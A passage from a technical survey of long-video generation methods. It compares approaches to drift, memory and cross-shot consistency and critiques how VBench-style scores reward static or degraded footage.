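Bendel and colleagues tested only video-to-video generation, in which existing footage guides every frame. The guide might be the outlines of objects, the distance of each surface from the camera, or an actor's pose. It determines the layout and movement in advance, and the model supplies the appearance. The main test used five 30-minute fixed-camera videos. The researchers ran two existing models, LongLive and Reward Forcing, in both the ordinary order and the tree.

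| Model | Order | Image quality | Change between resets | Jump at a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | Ordinary | 61.82 | 5.94 | 6.54 |
| LongLive | Tree | 68.46 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Reward Forcing | Ordinary | 63.48 | 3.15 | 5.08 |
| Reward Forcing | Tree | 69.64 | 1.43 | 1.23 |

In the ordinary order, the software clears the stored history about every 192 seconds, which can make the picture jump. The last two columns give the change in image quality between and across these resets, with the tree versions measured at the same times. The gains are large for both models. Some of the improvement may come from using the original Wan model for the first anchors, instead of the faster versions that filled the gaps.

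The researchers also made videos of more than 40 minutes with LTX-2.3, a different base model. These examples come without a scored comparison, but they make it more likely that the method isn't specific to Wan.

Consistency is a weaker point. Neighbouring gaps share an anchor, but the model has no reference for an object that appears in neither of a gap's anchors. Hands and other things that entered the picture between anchors could look slightly different each time, and Bendel and colleagues saw this in all five videos. A bad anchor also damages everything made from it, although the software can redo a single bad gap on its own.

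The fixed camera matters because Wan was trained on continuous footage and has trouble generating frames that are far apart in time. With a fixed camera, even those frames look much alike. In a test with a one-minute drone flight, the anchors copied the look of the first frame and didn't reflect the changing landscape. The current version also can't handle several shots or make long videos from text alone. It suits videos like an hour-long interview, where the camera stays still and the guide footage already exists.

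### Keyframes for a moving camera

In *DCARL*, Ouyang, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to make the widely spaced frames, or keyframes, which lets the camera move. Their system starts from one image, a text description and a planned camera path. One network, based on the small Wan model, makes the keyframes together. A second network then fills in the video from start to finish, using the nearby keyframes and the last finished frame.

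The training data came from 480 hours of driving footage, so the scenery changes constantly as the car moves. In the main test, the researchers trained the competing models further on the same task and generated 150 32-second driving videos. FID measures how much generated frames differ statistically from real ones, and FVD does the same for short stretches of video, so lower scores are better on both.

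| System | FID, first 8 s | FID, last 8 s | FVD, first 8 s | FVD, last 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 26.2 | 119.4 | 533.5 | 4,183.8 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 27.2 | 33.1 | 582.0 | 602.0 |
| DCARL | 19.6 | 28.6 | 191.4 | 313.8 |

Stable Virtual Camera also makes distant views first, then fills in the views between them. Its scores started out worse than DCARL's but declined less, so the order of generation probably explains much of the stability. Removing the keyframes from DCARL's second stage raised the error in the camera's path from 0.237 to 0.387.

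Keyframes can introduce errors of their own. The second network tended to copy them, so the car seemed to pause at one keyframe and fade into the next. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this copying by adding noise to the keyframes during both training and generation, which lowered FVD from 246.5 to 201.7 on 16-second videos.

Their analysis explains when keyframes stop drift and when they only slow it. The error in the frames between two keyframes is at most a weighted average of the errors in those keyframes, plus an amount that depends on the distance between them. If a model makes all the keyframes together, this limit doesn't grow with the length of the video. But one call can make only so many keyframes, so in a much longer video they have to be farther apart or the model has to continue them in sequence. Continuing them in sequence lets errors build up again, though more slowly. With a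 keyframe every eight frames, the model continues its own keyframes an eighth as often as it would continue single frames.

DCARL has shown this for half a minute of driving, with no cuts and no characters to keep consistent. Even there, the plants in the middle of a roundabout ended up in the wrong place, and one planned turn took the car through a pedestrian island.

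## How can a model remember what it showed minutes ago?

A model that extends a video in chunks usually uses a sliding window of recent frames. Its KV cache stores attention data for those frames and drops the oldest data as new frames arrive. If a character is off screen for longer than the window, the cache no longer holds data from any frame that showed them, so the model has to generate their appearance again without that reference when they return.

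*RECAP-Forcing* (2026) describes a test of this with a window of 1.5 seconds. Each video has 3 seconds of an empty scene, 6 seconds with a subject in it, 7.5 seconds with the scene empty again, and 7.5 seconds with the subject back. The subject leaves at second 9, so the last frame showing it drops out of the window at second 10.5. When the subject returns at second 16.5, the window reaches back only to second 15.

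The researchers also clear the window at each change of prompt, which removes any traces of the subject that might remain in data from the empty frames. The base model then has only the prompt to work from, and the returning subject often looks different. A prompt that mentions a red coat will probably produce a red coat, but not the same collar and buttons. Keeping a separate store of attention data from the subject's first appearance improved both test measures.

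### Keeping the first frames

A simpler addition to the window is an attention sink, a set of frames from the start of the video that the software never discards. The idea comes from language models, where keeping the first tokens of a text restored much of the performance lost by using a sliding window. *LoL* examines two video models, LongLive and Self-Forcing++, in which the cache holds 12 latent frames, always including the video's first three. Each latent frame covers four video frames, so at 16 frames per second the cache represents about three seconds of video.

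The sink gives every new chunk a fairly clean picture of the opening, including its colours and any face that appears there. It can't help the model remember a character who first enters at second 20 and returns at second 60.

Sinks also cause a failure that *LoL* calls sink-collapse, in which the video jumps back to its first frames and starts again from there. A hiker who has walked from a village into a forest, for example, may suddenly be back in the village. Both models collapsed at latent frames 132 and 201, about 33 and 50 seconds into the video. This happened at the same frames for different prompts and different starting noise, so the cause had to be in the network's design.

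### Why the video snaps back

Each token in an attention layer has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more information the first draws from the second. Most current video models add information about time with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of these numbers by an angle proportional to the frame's position. Pair number i turns by

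ω_i = 10,000^(−2i/d)

radians per latent frame, where d is the number of values that encode time. Because queries and keys rotate in the same way, the effect on the match depends only on how far apart the two frames are.

The trouble is that rotations repeat, like the hands of a clock. Suppose there were only three pairs, which returned to their starting angles every 6, 10 and 15 frames. After 30 frames all three would be back where they began, and the model could not tell a frame 30 steps away from the current one by its position. The real pairs don't all line up again so neatly, but many of them can come close at the same time. *LoL* measures this with

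C(Δ) = |(1/K) × Σ e^(jω_iΔ)|

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length one that points at the angle of one pair after Δ frames. C is the length of the average of all K arrows, which is 1 when they all point the same way and close to 0 when they point in all directions. The collapses happened almost exactly at local peaks of C.

An earlier explanation, developed for models that generate a whole clip at once, was that repetition comes from the single pair whose period is closest to it. For the collapse at frame 132, the closest pair has a period of 118 frames, which is a poor match. Changing the speed of that pair, or of any other single pair, didn't prevent the collapse.

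The collapse also happens partly because all the attention heads in a layer use the same rotation speeds. Each head has its own queries and keys, so the heads normally draw on different frames, and one head that relies too much on the sink does little harm. But the shared speeds make their peaks coincide. In the collapsed frames, nearly all the heads in a layer gave the sink a large weight at once, and the model copied the opening picture.

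The fix is to give each head slightly different speeds by changing the base number in the formula:

base for head h = 10,000 × (1 + 0.8 × r_h)

r_h is a random number between −1 and 1, so the bases range from 2,000 to 18,000 and the peaks fall at different times. The method needs no retraining. Changing the base for all heads by the same amount only moves the collapse to another moment. Collapses were still visible with a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, while factors above 0.8 reduced motion or quality.

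*LoL* compares several remedies on 100-second videos. These are the results for LongLive, where lower numbers are better in the first two columns:

| Position method | Worst snap-back | Average snap-back | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.06 | 30.54 | 34.62 |
| All positions squeezed into the range before the first collapse | 4.97 | 2.27 | 0.35 |
| Different base for each head | 16.67 | 3.93 | 35.27 |

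Squeezing the positions together gives the best snap-back scores, but only because the video almost stops moving. Using different bases removes most of the snap-back and keeps the motion. Results for Self-Forcing++ were similar, with average snap-back falling from 34.11 to 6.12.

### What the 12-hour videos contain

The *LoL* software gets past the base model's limit of 4 minutes 15 seconds by creating position labels and starting noise as needed and decoding the latents a few at a time. Its 12-hour examples include the jellyfish, the mountain flight and a wingsuit flyer racing through a narrow valley. A one-hour video with several prompts moves past coloured trees, swirling leaves and yellow grass. A ten-minute video with many more prompt changes shows a car chase through neon-lit streets, with explosions.

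The published scores cover only videos of 75 and 100 seconds. A 12-hour video is 432 times as long as the longest of these, so its quality can be judged only from the footage itself. The fix makes collapses rare but doesn't rule them out, and the longest videos can lose variety. *LoL* acknowledges that the model has no long-term memory mechanism, so a subject that leaves the picture or stays hidden for a long time may look different when it returns.

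### Staying within familiar positions

*Infinity-RoPE* (Yesiltepe, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids large position numbers. Its base model was trained on five-second clips of 21 latent frames, so the method never uses a position above 21. Once the video reaches that length, each new chunk of three latent frames gets positions 19, 20 and 21, and the software shifts the positions of the cached frames back to match. The model therefore never has to handle a distance of 132 or 201 frames. If the cache grows beyond 21 frames, the oldest ones all share position 1, so the model can still use what they show but not the order in which they came.

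When the user changes the prompt, the same system clears its memory of every latent frame except the first and the latest. A man who was standing can then start jumping at once, without interference from data made under the old prompt. But the system also loses anything that appeared only in the frames between.

On four-minute videos, Infinity-RoPE scored 0.831 overall on VBench, ahead of Rolling Forcing at 0.802 and Self Forcing at 0.685. Its subject-consistency score was 0.926, although its cache held only six latent frames, or about a second and a half of video. A model can score this well with so little memory because the measure doesn't require the subject to leave and come back.

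Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Streaming Video Generation via Hybrid Attention with Decoupled Distillation*, argue that limiting positions only during use doesn't make long videos stable enough, so they also apply the limit in training. The improvement seems modest. In their test of individual components on 30-second videos, it raised the total VBench score from 81.56 to 81.85.

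Hybrid Forcing, a method from Li and colleagues, keeps a window of recent frames and a trace of the frames that leave it. Before discarding a frame, it combines the frame's keys and values and adds the result to a running sum of fixed size. New frames can draw on both the sum and the window. The running sum and a faster form of attention inside the window together raised the total score from 80.25 to 81.56 and the motion score from 53 to 67. But the sum blends hundreds of frames, so it probably preserves the general look of a kitchen better than the pattern on one plate. Li and colleagues show videos of more than ten minutes, but their long-video scores are for 30-second videos.

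### Compressing old frames

Changing the position numbers can stabilise a video, but it doesn't restore information that the model no longer receives. To do that, a system has to keep more of the past. Some systems store the scene in 3D, while others use the earlier frames.

FramePack, which halves the weight of each older frame, does so by halving its number of tokens. In a typical model, one latent frame at 480p takes up 1,560 tokens, so the total is

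1,560 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 3,120 tokens

at most, for a history of any length. The price is that the tenth frame back has only about three tokens, far too few for a recognisable face. Zhang and Agrawala also describe schedules that shrink old frames less quickly or keep an important one, such as the user's starting image, at full size.

Making room for more frames had little effect in their tests. With ordinary forward generation of 30-second videos, a version with room for 19 latent frames scored 71.08% on facial similarity, while one with room for 585, more than enough for the whole video, scored 71.35%. The test didn't separately measure faces that left the picture and returned, so a benefit there may have gone unnoticed. Still, keeping very small copies of old frames doesn't seem to improve facial similarity much.

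### Finding the relevant frames

Most of a long video is irrelevant at any given moment. When a woman returns to a café, the model needs the earlier café scenes and a clear view of her face, but not the ten minutes she spent on a train. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Contexts for Long Video Generation*, build this selection into the attention layers:

1. The software divides the video's tokens into groups along natural boundaries, such as frames and shots.
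2. It averages the keys in each group to get one summary key.
3. Each token compares its query with all the summary keys and selects the few groups that match best.
4. The token then attends to those groups, to its own shot and to the full text prompt.

The selection has no separate network to train. If a selected group is useless, ordinary training adjusts the queries and keys so that group matches less well next time.

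The experiments used scenes of eight shots, each eight seconds long, with about 180,000 tokens per scene. Each token attends to the roughly 22,500 tokens in its own shot and, by the researchers' cost estimate, about 5,000 more from five selected groups, which together make up roughly 15% of the scene. This took less than a seventh of the attention computation that full attention needs and made generation 2.2 times as fast. The results were about as good as with full attention, with subject consistency at 0.942 against 0.938 and background consistency almost the same. Picture quality fell slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

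In one early version, the selection went wrong because shots could select later shots as well as earlier ones. Shots 9 and 11 selected each other and lost most of their connection to the rest of the video, so the story got stuck instead of cutting from a café to a riverbank. Cai and colleagues solved this by allowing each group to select only earlier groups. They haven't tested the method on scenes longer than about a minute.

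*BlockVid* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) searches through stored chunks instead. After each chunk, it keeps only the tokens that received the most attention, enough to cover 98% of the total. For the next chunk, it compares the new prompt with all the old ones and retrieves the two chunks whose prompts are closest in meaning. The model receives these along with the two most recent chunks.

BlockVid also tries to make later chunks depend on earlier, cleaner ones. During training, early chunks get less noise so that they establish the scene clearly, and later chunks get more so that they have to rely on what came before. An extra training term pulls each chunk towards an average of the most relevant earlier chunks. To smooth the transition between chunks, the software shuffles the starting noise of a few frames at the boundary.

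On the researchers' own benchmark of minute-long videos, replacing a sliding window with this cache reduced subject drift by 12%, from 0.0961 to 0.0844. Retrieving chunks by prompt accounted for just over half of that gain, and storing fewer tokens accounted for the rest. For the background, storing fewer tokens accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain. That fits the idea that a cache full of unneeded data mainly helps to pass on errors.

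Searching by prompt can miss an earlier scene in the same location if the prompts don't mention the location. For example, the prompt for minute 1 might be "she makes coffee" and the prompt for minute 8 "he finds the letter", even though both scenes take place in the same kitchen.

### Storing the past in network weights

Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025), in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, store no old frames at all. They add layers that each contain a small neural network, and this network keeps learning while the model generates the video. For each token x_t, the software updates the small network's weights W:

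W_t = W_(t−1) − η × ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the small network reconstructs one version of the token from another, and η sets the step size. A network that has learned to reconstruct the tokens of a cartoon mouse holds some information about what the mouse looks like. The layer's output is the updated network's prediction, which carries that information to the rest of the model.

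Ordinary attention covers only three-second segments, while the new layers process the whole minute in both directions. Their computation grows in proportion to the video's length. With full attention, a one-minute video would have taken 11 times as long as 20 separate three-second clips.

The researchers trained the system on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons and had people compare its videos with those of other methods with fixed-size memories. It had a small lead of 34 Elo points, which on the usual scale means viewers would prefer its video about 55% of the time. Its videos tell stories with several scenes but still contain visible faults, which Dalal and colleagues attribute mainly to the base model. The small network also has a fixed number of weights, so it has to store more information in the same space when the video is longer.

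### Separate memories for the shot and the story

Within a shot, the model needs exact recent frames to continue a movement smoothly. After a cut, those frames can hinder it because the new picture should look different, but the characters still have to match. *FilmWeaver* (Luo, Li and colleagues) therefore uses two caches.

The software keeps two caches. The temporal cache holds recent frames of the current shot, with older ones compressed more. The shot cache holds key frames from earlier shots, which the software selects by comparing them with the new prompt. At a cut, the software empties the temporal cache and refills the shot cache. It then uses both to extend the new shot. In one example, a chase through a forest runs over eight shots.

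| Version | Character consistency | Overall consistency | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shot cache | 68.11 | 65.44 | 31.79 |
| No temporal cache | 70.79 | 70.57 | 30.70 |
| Both caches, no added noise | 72.36 | 75.92 | 28.12 |
| Both caches, with noise | 74.61 | 75.12 | 31.23 |

Both caches clearly help. The last two rows show a side effect of memory, which Luo and colleagues call "copy-paste". When the memories were clean, the model copied them too closely and gave too little weight to the prompt. For example, when the prompt moved a car from a dirt road to a snowy one, the dirt road remained. Adding noise to the caches and mixing in irrelevant pictures during training made the model follow the prompt better but slightly reduced overall consistency. The shot cache gets much more noise than the temporal cache, because too much noise in recent frames makes the motion less coherent.

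### When remembering makes things worse

A system that retrieves an old frame also brings back any errors in it. Zhang and Agrawala measured this conflict between memory and drift by giving the same base model different ways of using its history. One version added noise to the earlier frames, so the model relied on them less. Another, called history guidance, estimated the next frames once with the history and once with pure noise in its place, then exaggerated the difference between the two, so the model relied on the history more.

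| Use of history | Facial similarity | Change in sharpness from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy history | 77.92% | 4.35% |
| History guidance | 83.42% | 7.35% |
| FramePack, generating backwards | 82.11% | 2.25% |

Relying more on history kept faces more alike but also increased drift. FramePack did well on both measures, mostly because it generated the video's sections in reverse order, from the end back towards the user's starting image. Each new section was therefore closer to an image without errors.

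Yesiltepe and colleagues found similar results when they tested Infinity-RoPE. As they enlarged the cache of recent frames, image quality and motion gradually declined, while subject and background consistency stayed about the same. Choosing a few early, clean frames seems more promising than keeping as many as possible.

Even a perfect picture from earlier in a video can be the wrong one to use. *More Memory, Better Videos?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. In the first, the prompt mentions a dead man's jacket, and the man reappears. In the second, the scene needs an orange dinghy from a moment earlier, but the system retrieves a similar white one. In the third, a character's scarf has become a short cape, but the system retrieves older pictures and restores the scarf. A search for similar images can't solve the first or third case, because the old pictures do show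 the right person. The system also has to track what has happened in the story since.

### Generating for an hour and remembering for an hour

A model with a three-second cache can generate an hour of video, as long as each chunk believably continues the last. But to remember for an hour, it has to reproduce something specific that has been out of view for most of that time. *The Past Frames the Future* treats consistency in content that stays visible as only a baseline for testing memory.

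Tests with content that disappears and returns are recent. According to *MosaiChunk* (2026), existing benchmarks didn't systematically check what happens when something returns after its original frames have left the window. Its benchmark tests this with 100 prompted disappearances and 150 scenes in which the camera turns away and back. *WorldMemBench* (2026) has 200 cases in which people, objects and places should look the same on every return, and 60 in which something should have changed while out of view.

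A fair test also needs a baseline for how similar the video's frames are in general. In a video of one long white corridor, any two frames look alike, so a close match when the camera returns to the same spot proves little. *Recast the Past* (2026) therefore compares pairs of frames that show the same place with other pairs that are equally far apart in time. Only the extra similarity within the same-place pairs is evidence of memory.

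The results so far are weak. *MemoBench* (2026) tests disappearing and reappearing objects in 360 clips, and no model scored above 0.6 for object reappearance. Models that followed camera instructions also had trouble, so camera control alone doesn't ensure that objects persist.

To remember an hour of video, a model needs a way to find the right part of it as well as somewhere to store it. At 16 frames per second and 480p, an hour of video has about 22.5 million tokens, compared with fewer than 19,000 in a cache of 12 latent frames. Software could keep that much data outside the model and retrieve a small part of it for each chunk, as BlockVid does for a minute of video. It would have to find the right few seconds among 1,200 times as much material as the cache holds, and choose frames generated before the errors set in. A direct test would show a door in the first minute, keep it out of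 sight, and return to it an hour later with a prompt that doesn't mention its colour. The absence in the *RECAP-Forcing* test lasts 7.5 seconds, or 1/480 as long.

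## What is given up to keep a long video stable, and do the scores show it?

Many methods that keep a long video stable also reduce the movement in it. The usual automatic scores can hide this, because a video in which almost nothing happens looks very consistent. Some scores even rise as the picture gets worse.

### How the scores work

Most comparisons of long-video methods use *VBench* (2024), a benchmark designed for short clips, or its extension VBench-Long. In November, *Wave Forcing* (2026) still used VBench-Long to evaluate videos of about 100 seconds.

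To measure subject consistency, the software passes each frame through DINO, an image-recognition network that turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. It scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is 1 when they match exactly and falls as they differ. The score compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it:

subject consistency = average over t = 2 … T of ½ × (d_1 · d_t + d_(t−1) · d_t)

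Here d_t is the embedding of frame t, and T is the number of frames. Background consistency uses the same formula with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

Suppose a generated video shows a woman walking down a street and turning to look in a shop window. A typical frame might have a similarity of 0.86 to the first frame and 0.98 to the previous one, which average 0.92. If the model had repeated the first frame for a minute, every similarity would be 1 and the score would be perfect.

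| Score | What the software measures | Result for a frozen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and background consistency | Similarity of each frame to the first and previous frames | 100 |
| Motion smoothness | How well a second network can fill in every other frame after the software removes it | About 100 |
| Dynamic degree (motion) | Share of videos that move noticeably, judged by the fastest-moving 5% of the picture | 0 |
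| Aesthetic quality | A network's rating of how attractive each frame is | Same as the photograph |
| Imaging quality | A network's rating of blur, noise and over-exposure in each frame | Same as the photograph |

*VBench* includes the motion score because static videos have an unfair advantage on the consistency scores. But motion often has little effect on the combined score. *Prospective Forcing* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which rescales each score to a standard range and gives motion half the weight of each other score. The weights of the six VBench-Long scores add up to 5.5, so a model that froze every video would lose only 0.5/5.5, or 9.1 points out of 100, compared with one whose videos all moved.

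### Less movement, higher consistency

In *LoL*, squeezing LongLive's position numbers together left its videos nearly frozen. Subject consistency rose from 97.53 to 99.65, the highest of any LongLive version in the test, but imaging quality fell from 69.59 to 56.47.

Smaller losses of motion can also raise consistency scores. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) compares Self Forcing with a version that changes where training stops tracing errors back, using three starting models and five-second clips. With one model, subject consistency rose from 0.911 to 0.963 while the motion score fell from 0.989 to 0.703, and a second model showed the same pattern. With the third, both scores rose slightly, so greater consistency doesn't always require less movement.

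*LongTake* provides a broader comparison of ten systems at 30 and 60 seconds. These are seven of them, including Causal Forcing, another model that generates video in chunks:

| System | Subject consistency, 30 s | Subject consistency, 60 s | Motion, 30 s | Motion, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Gradient Forcing | 98.19 | 98.42 | 51.30 | 53.06 |
| LongLive | 98.03 | 98.40 | 41.25 | 37.04 |
| Self Forcing | 97.43 | 97.27 | 40.42 | 44.21 |
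| Reward Forcing | 97.26 | 97.29 | 66.98 | 80.23 |
| LongTake | 96.83 | 96.78 | 90.73 | 94.72 |
| Causal Forcing | 96.10 | 95.96 | 69.38 | 59.86 |
| Rolling Forcing | 96.04 | 95.81 | 93.44 | 95.69 |

The 30-second and 60-second videos used different prompts, so comparing systems within a column is safer than reading a trend across columns. Across all ten systems, the correlation between subject consistency and motion is about −0.8 at 30 seconds and −0.7 at 60. In one example, where the prompt describes a woman walking through Tokyo, the three systems with the least motion at 30 seconds (the first three in the table) kept her in nearly the same pose and position from second 8 onwards. Two of these systems have the highest subject-consistency scores of the ten.

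LongTake shows that the trade-off can be reduced. Training on real long videos gave it nearly twice the motion of Self Gradient Forcing at 30 seconds, though it scored 1.4 points lower on both subject consistency and aesthetic quality.

The weight given to each measure can decide which method has the higher average. In a test of 15-second videos, *Collaborative Forcing* (2026) reports that its LongLive version scored higher than the baseline on five of the six measures, including subject consistency (92.48, up from 88.52), but lower on motion (66.67, down from 87.50). With equal weights, the baseline leads by 82.66 to 81.11. If motion counts half as much as each other measure, the new method leads by 82.4 to 82.2, leaving aside the official rescaling.

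Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For one-minute videos from Self Forcing, *LongTake* reports a subject consistency of 97.27, while Zhang and colleagues report 84.81 in their BlockVid paper. That gap is nearly five times the difference between the best and worst systems in the *LongTake* test. The two papers used different prompts and may have applied the measure differently.

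### Smaller pictures, faster models

Most of the evidence on minute-long continuous video comes from small models that produce low-resolution video. LongTake, BlockVid, Self-Forcing++ and the models in *LoL* all have about 1.3 billion parameters and usually produce video 480 pixels high. At 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames per second, a model produces about 6.4 million pixels per second of video. Sand.ai's MAGI-2, which makes 1080p video at 25 frames per second, produces about eight times as many, but only for 30 seconds in one pass.

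This matters for faces. If a standing actor fills most of a 480-pixel-high picture, the head is only about 50 pixels tall, or roughly three tokens. A small change in the shape of the eyes may be impossible to see at that size but obvious on a cinema screen. *LongTake* does not show whether its results would hold with a larger model or beyond 60 seconds.

Faster generation also lowers quality, although the loss looks modest on short clips. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the original Wan model generated 0.78 frames per second and scored 84.67 on VBench. Self-Forcing++ generated 17 frames per second, about 22 times as many, and scored 83.11. Much of the gain in speed comes from using fewer denoising steps, which may do more harm in longer videos. *TGuide* (2026) reports that halving Self Forcing's steps from four to two lowered imaging quality by 0.34 points for 81 frames (about five seconds)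 and by 0.97 points for 333 frames (about 20 seconds).

Keeping less history also reduces computation but may lose detail. When Zhang and colleagues had BlockVid store enough tokens to cover 97% of attention instead of 98%, all five of their drift measures got worse, though the error for the subject rose by only 3%.

*Focused Forcing* (2026) seems to avoid this trade-off by choosing which stored frames the model uses. It made Self Forcing 1.45 times as fast and raised its average VBench-Long score from 76.58 to 80.00. But 3.3 of the 3.4 points gained came from the motion score, which rose by almost 20 points, so the average is very weak evidence of whether fine detail survived.

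### Higher scores for damaged frames

The scores for individual frames have a different weakness. Cui and colleagues found that VBench can score damaged frames higher than normal ones. In one of their examples, degraded frames late in a video scored 77.13 on imaging quality, while normal frames early in the video scored 69.03. In another, over-exposed frames scored 64.01 on aesthetic quality, compared with 50.88 for correctly exposed ones.

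These examples show that the error can happen, but not how often. *TGuide* reports results for Self Forcing that fit the criticism. From 81 frames to 333, aesthetic quality fell from 67.20 to 64.63, but imaging quality rose from 68.93 to 69.87. One likely reason is that drift often adds contrast and false fine detail. A network trained to detect blur may rate such a picture highly even though its skin tones look wrong.

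Cui and colleagues instead use a visual stability score, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each video for over-exposure and accumulated errors. This changes the ranking considerably. At 50 seconds, the older model CausVid had the highest frame quality of the five systems tested, at 61.56, just ahead of Self-Forcing++ at 60.82. On visual stability, CausVid scored 40.47 and Self-Forcing++ scored 90.94.

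Other researchers have adopted similar tests. For *LongLive-RAG* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the exposure of 20 randomly chosen 30-second videos. Gemini's instructions describe faults ranging from minor clipping of highlights to frames dominated by pure white or black. Because the instructions cover only exposure, a well-lit video could get full marks even if the actor's face had changed. The ratings also depend on how reliably Gemini notices errors, which is uncertain for any model watching a long video.

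### Measuring how much a video changes

An average over the whole video can hide a decline near the end. *Prospective Forcing* and *LongTake* therefore compare imaging quality in the first and last five seconds. In 60-second videos, imaging quality changed between these two segments by an average of 12.97 points for Causal Forcing and 2.69 for LongLive, while the two models' subject consistency scores differed by less than 2.5 points. A small change between the two ends doesn't rule out a badly damaged middle, and both ends may be poor.

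LV-Bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for BlockVid, follows the change throughout a video. It contains 1,000 real videos of at least 50 seconds, with a caption for every few seconds, and reserves a fifth of them for testing. Its main measure is Video Drift Error (VDE). The software divides a generated video into N equal segments, gives each a score Q_i, and adds up the changes from the first:

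VDE = sum over i = 2 … N of w_i × |Q_i − Q_1| / Q_1

The weight w_i is either N − i + 1 or its logarithm. For the subject version, Q_i is the average similarity between the subject in segment i and the subject in the first segment.

Suppose three one-minute videos each have five segments of 12 seconds. The linear weights for segments 2 to 5 are 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the first video, similarity falls by 5% of its starting value in each segment after the first, so the weighted total is 4 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.20 = 1.0.

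| Video | Scores for the five segments | VDE, linear weights | VDE, logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Brief dip, then recovery | 0.80, 0.64, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Sudden change at the end | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third video has the lowest error although its character becomes almost unrecognisable. Later segments get smaller weights, and logarithmic weighting gives the last segment a weight of zero. This is odd for a measure of drift, which usually gets worse with time. The total also grows with the number of segments, so two results are comparable only if both videos were divided in the same way.

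VDE and the older measure can give very different comparisons of the same models. On LV-Bench, FramePack and MAGI-1 had almost the same subject consistency, at 0.900 and 0.899, but FramePack's subject VDE was 4.40 and MAGI-1's was 0.31. Without human ratings of the same videos, it is hard to know which measure is more accurate.

BlockVid had the lowest subject VDE, at 0.084, followed by SkyReels-V2, the model it started from, at 0.109. But Zhang and colleagues had trained BlockVid on the four-fifths of LV-Bench not used for testing. Without that training, its error was 0.889, far worse than SkyReels-V2's. They attribute the improvement to training on longer videos, which is plausible, but the test videos come from the same collection as the training videos, which probably gave BlockVid an advantage.

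### Faults that the scores miss

Neither subject consistency nor VDE uses the reference image. If that image shows a woman with a narrow face and the model gives her a wide one throughout, both scores still look excellent because every frame matches the first.

These measures are also weak at detecting visible changes. *Focused Forcing* shows a Self Forcing video in which a dog and its surroundings become increasingly unstable. Self Forcing's average subject consistency in that test was still 96.61, close to the 96.81 that *VBench* reports for an example of a cow whose appearance stays stable.

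Even an abrupt return to the opening scene barely changes the score. A 100-second video at 16 frames per second has about 1,600 comparisons between neighbouring frames, and one jump affects only one of them. If that similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.5, the whole score would drop by about 0.015 points out of 100. The frames after the jump also look more like the first frame, which raises the half of the score that compares each frame with the first. In *LoL*, removing most of LongLive's jumps raised subject consistency only from 97.53 to 97.62.

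An object that vanishes between distant scenes is even harder to detect. If a blue vase is missing when the camera returns to a kitchen shelf, the rest of the kitchen may match perfectly, and the vase may fill only 1% of the picture. The background version of VDE wouldn't detect the change, because it measures how much of the background stays still from frame to frame, not whether it is the same background. Yet a correct cut to another room lowers the consistency score even if every object is in the right place.

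The motion score doesn't measure whether the story advances. If a woman lifts the same cup again and again for a minute, the video counts as dynamic because she is moving, and it is also consistent because her face, the cup and the kitchen stay the same. Any test for a stalled story has to compare the events on screen with those in the script, and weigh consistency against progress.

*LocoT2V-Bench*, as summarised by Paper Notes, evaluates more than picture quality, using videos longer than 10 seconds with several scenes and complex action. The 17 models it evaluated generally had strong visual quality but poor character consistency.

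Human ratings would be the best check on all these measures, but people also find long videos hard to judge. In *SLVMEval* (2026), crowd workers compare two long videos, one of which contains a deliberate fault. Workers who skip large parts often give unreliable answers, so the software makes them watch the section with the fault. This works because the researchers know where they put the fault. When a face drifts over ten minutes, nobody can mark the right section in advance, so a rater has to watch the whole video and remember how the face looked at the start.

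## Can characters and places stay the same across many separate shots?

When a video is made of separate segments, the software has to supply each segment with the details that should stay the same. Systems that do this with reference images can now keep characters recognisable through most of a five- or ten-minute story. Keeping places consistent is harder, and the best figures come from a check that ignores small differences.

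### From script to pictures to video

Most of these systems settle the look of a scene in still images and only then make it move. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VideoMemory*, describe a typical example, which works through a story one shot at a time:

1. A language model expands a short synopsis into a list of shots and names the characters, props and places in each.
2. For each of these, it searches a store of labelled reference images for one that fits the current point in the story.
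3. If nothing fits, an image model makes a new picture, using any older pictures of the same character or object as a guide. Anna at 60 can then still resemble Anna at 20.
4. The image model combines the chosen references into a keyframe, a still image of how the shot begins.
5. A video model turns the keyframe into a moving shot.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 54 scripts. Each script keeps one character, prop or place the same and changes everything else. The score is based on comparing image embeddings of each shot's middle frame with those of the first shot's middle frame. An exact match would score 1.

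| Shots in the story | Faces | Props | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The scores for faces and places don't fall as the number of shots grows. The stored picture of Anna is as clean at shot 12 as at shot 1, while a continuous video would have passed her face through every chunk in between. The prop scores vary more, but each number in the table comes from only six scripts.

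Without the store, the eight-shot scores fell to 0.51 for faces, 0.43 for props and 0.28 for places. Places probably lose the most because a prompt leaves out so many of their details. One of the test stories is set in a cluttered garage, and no short description would list every tool and shelf.

### One fixed frame or two?

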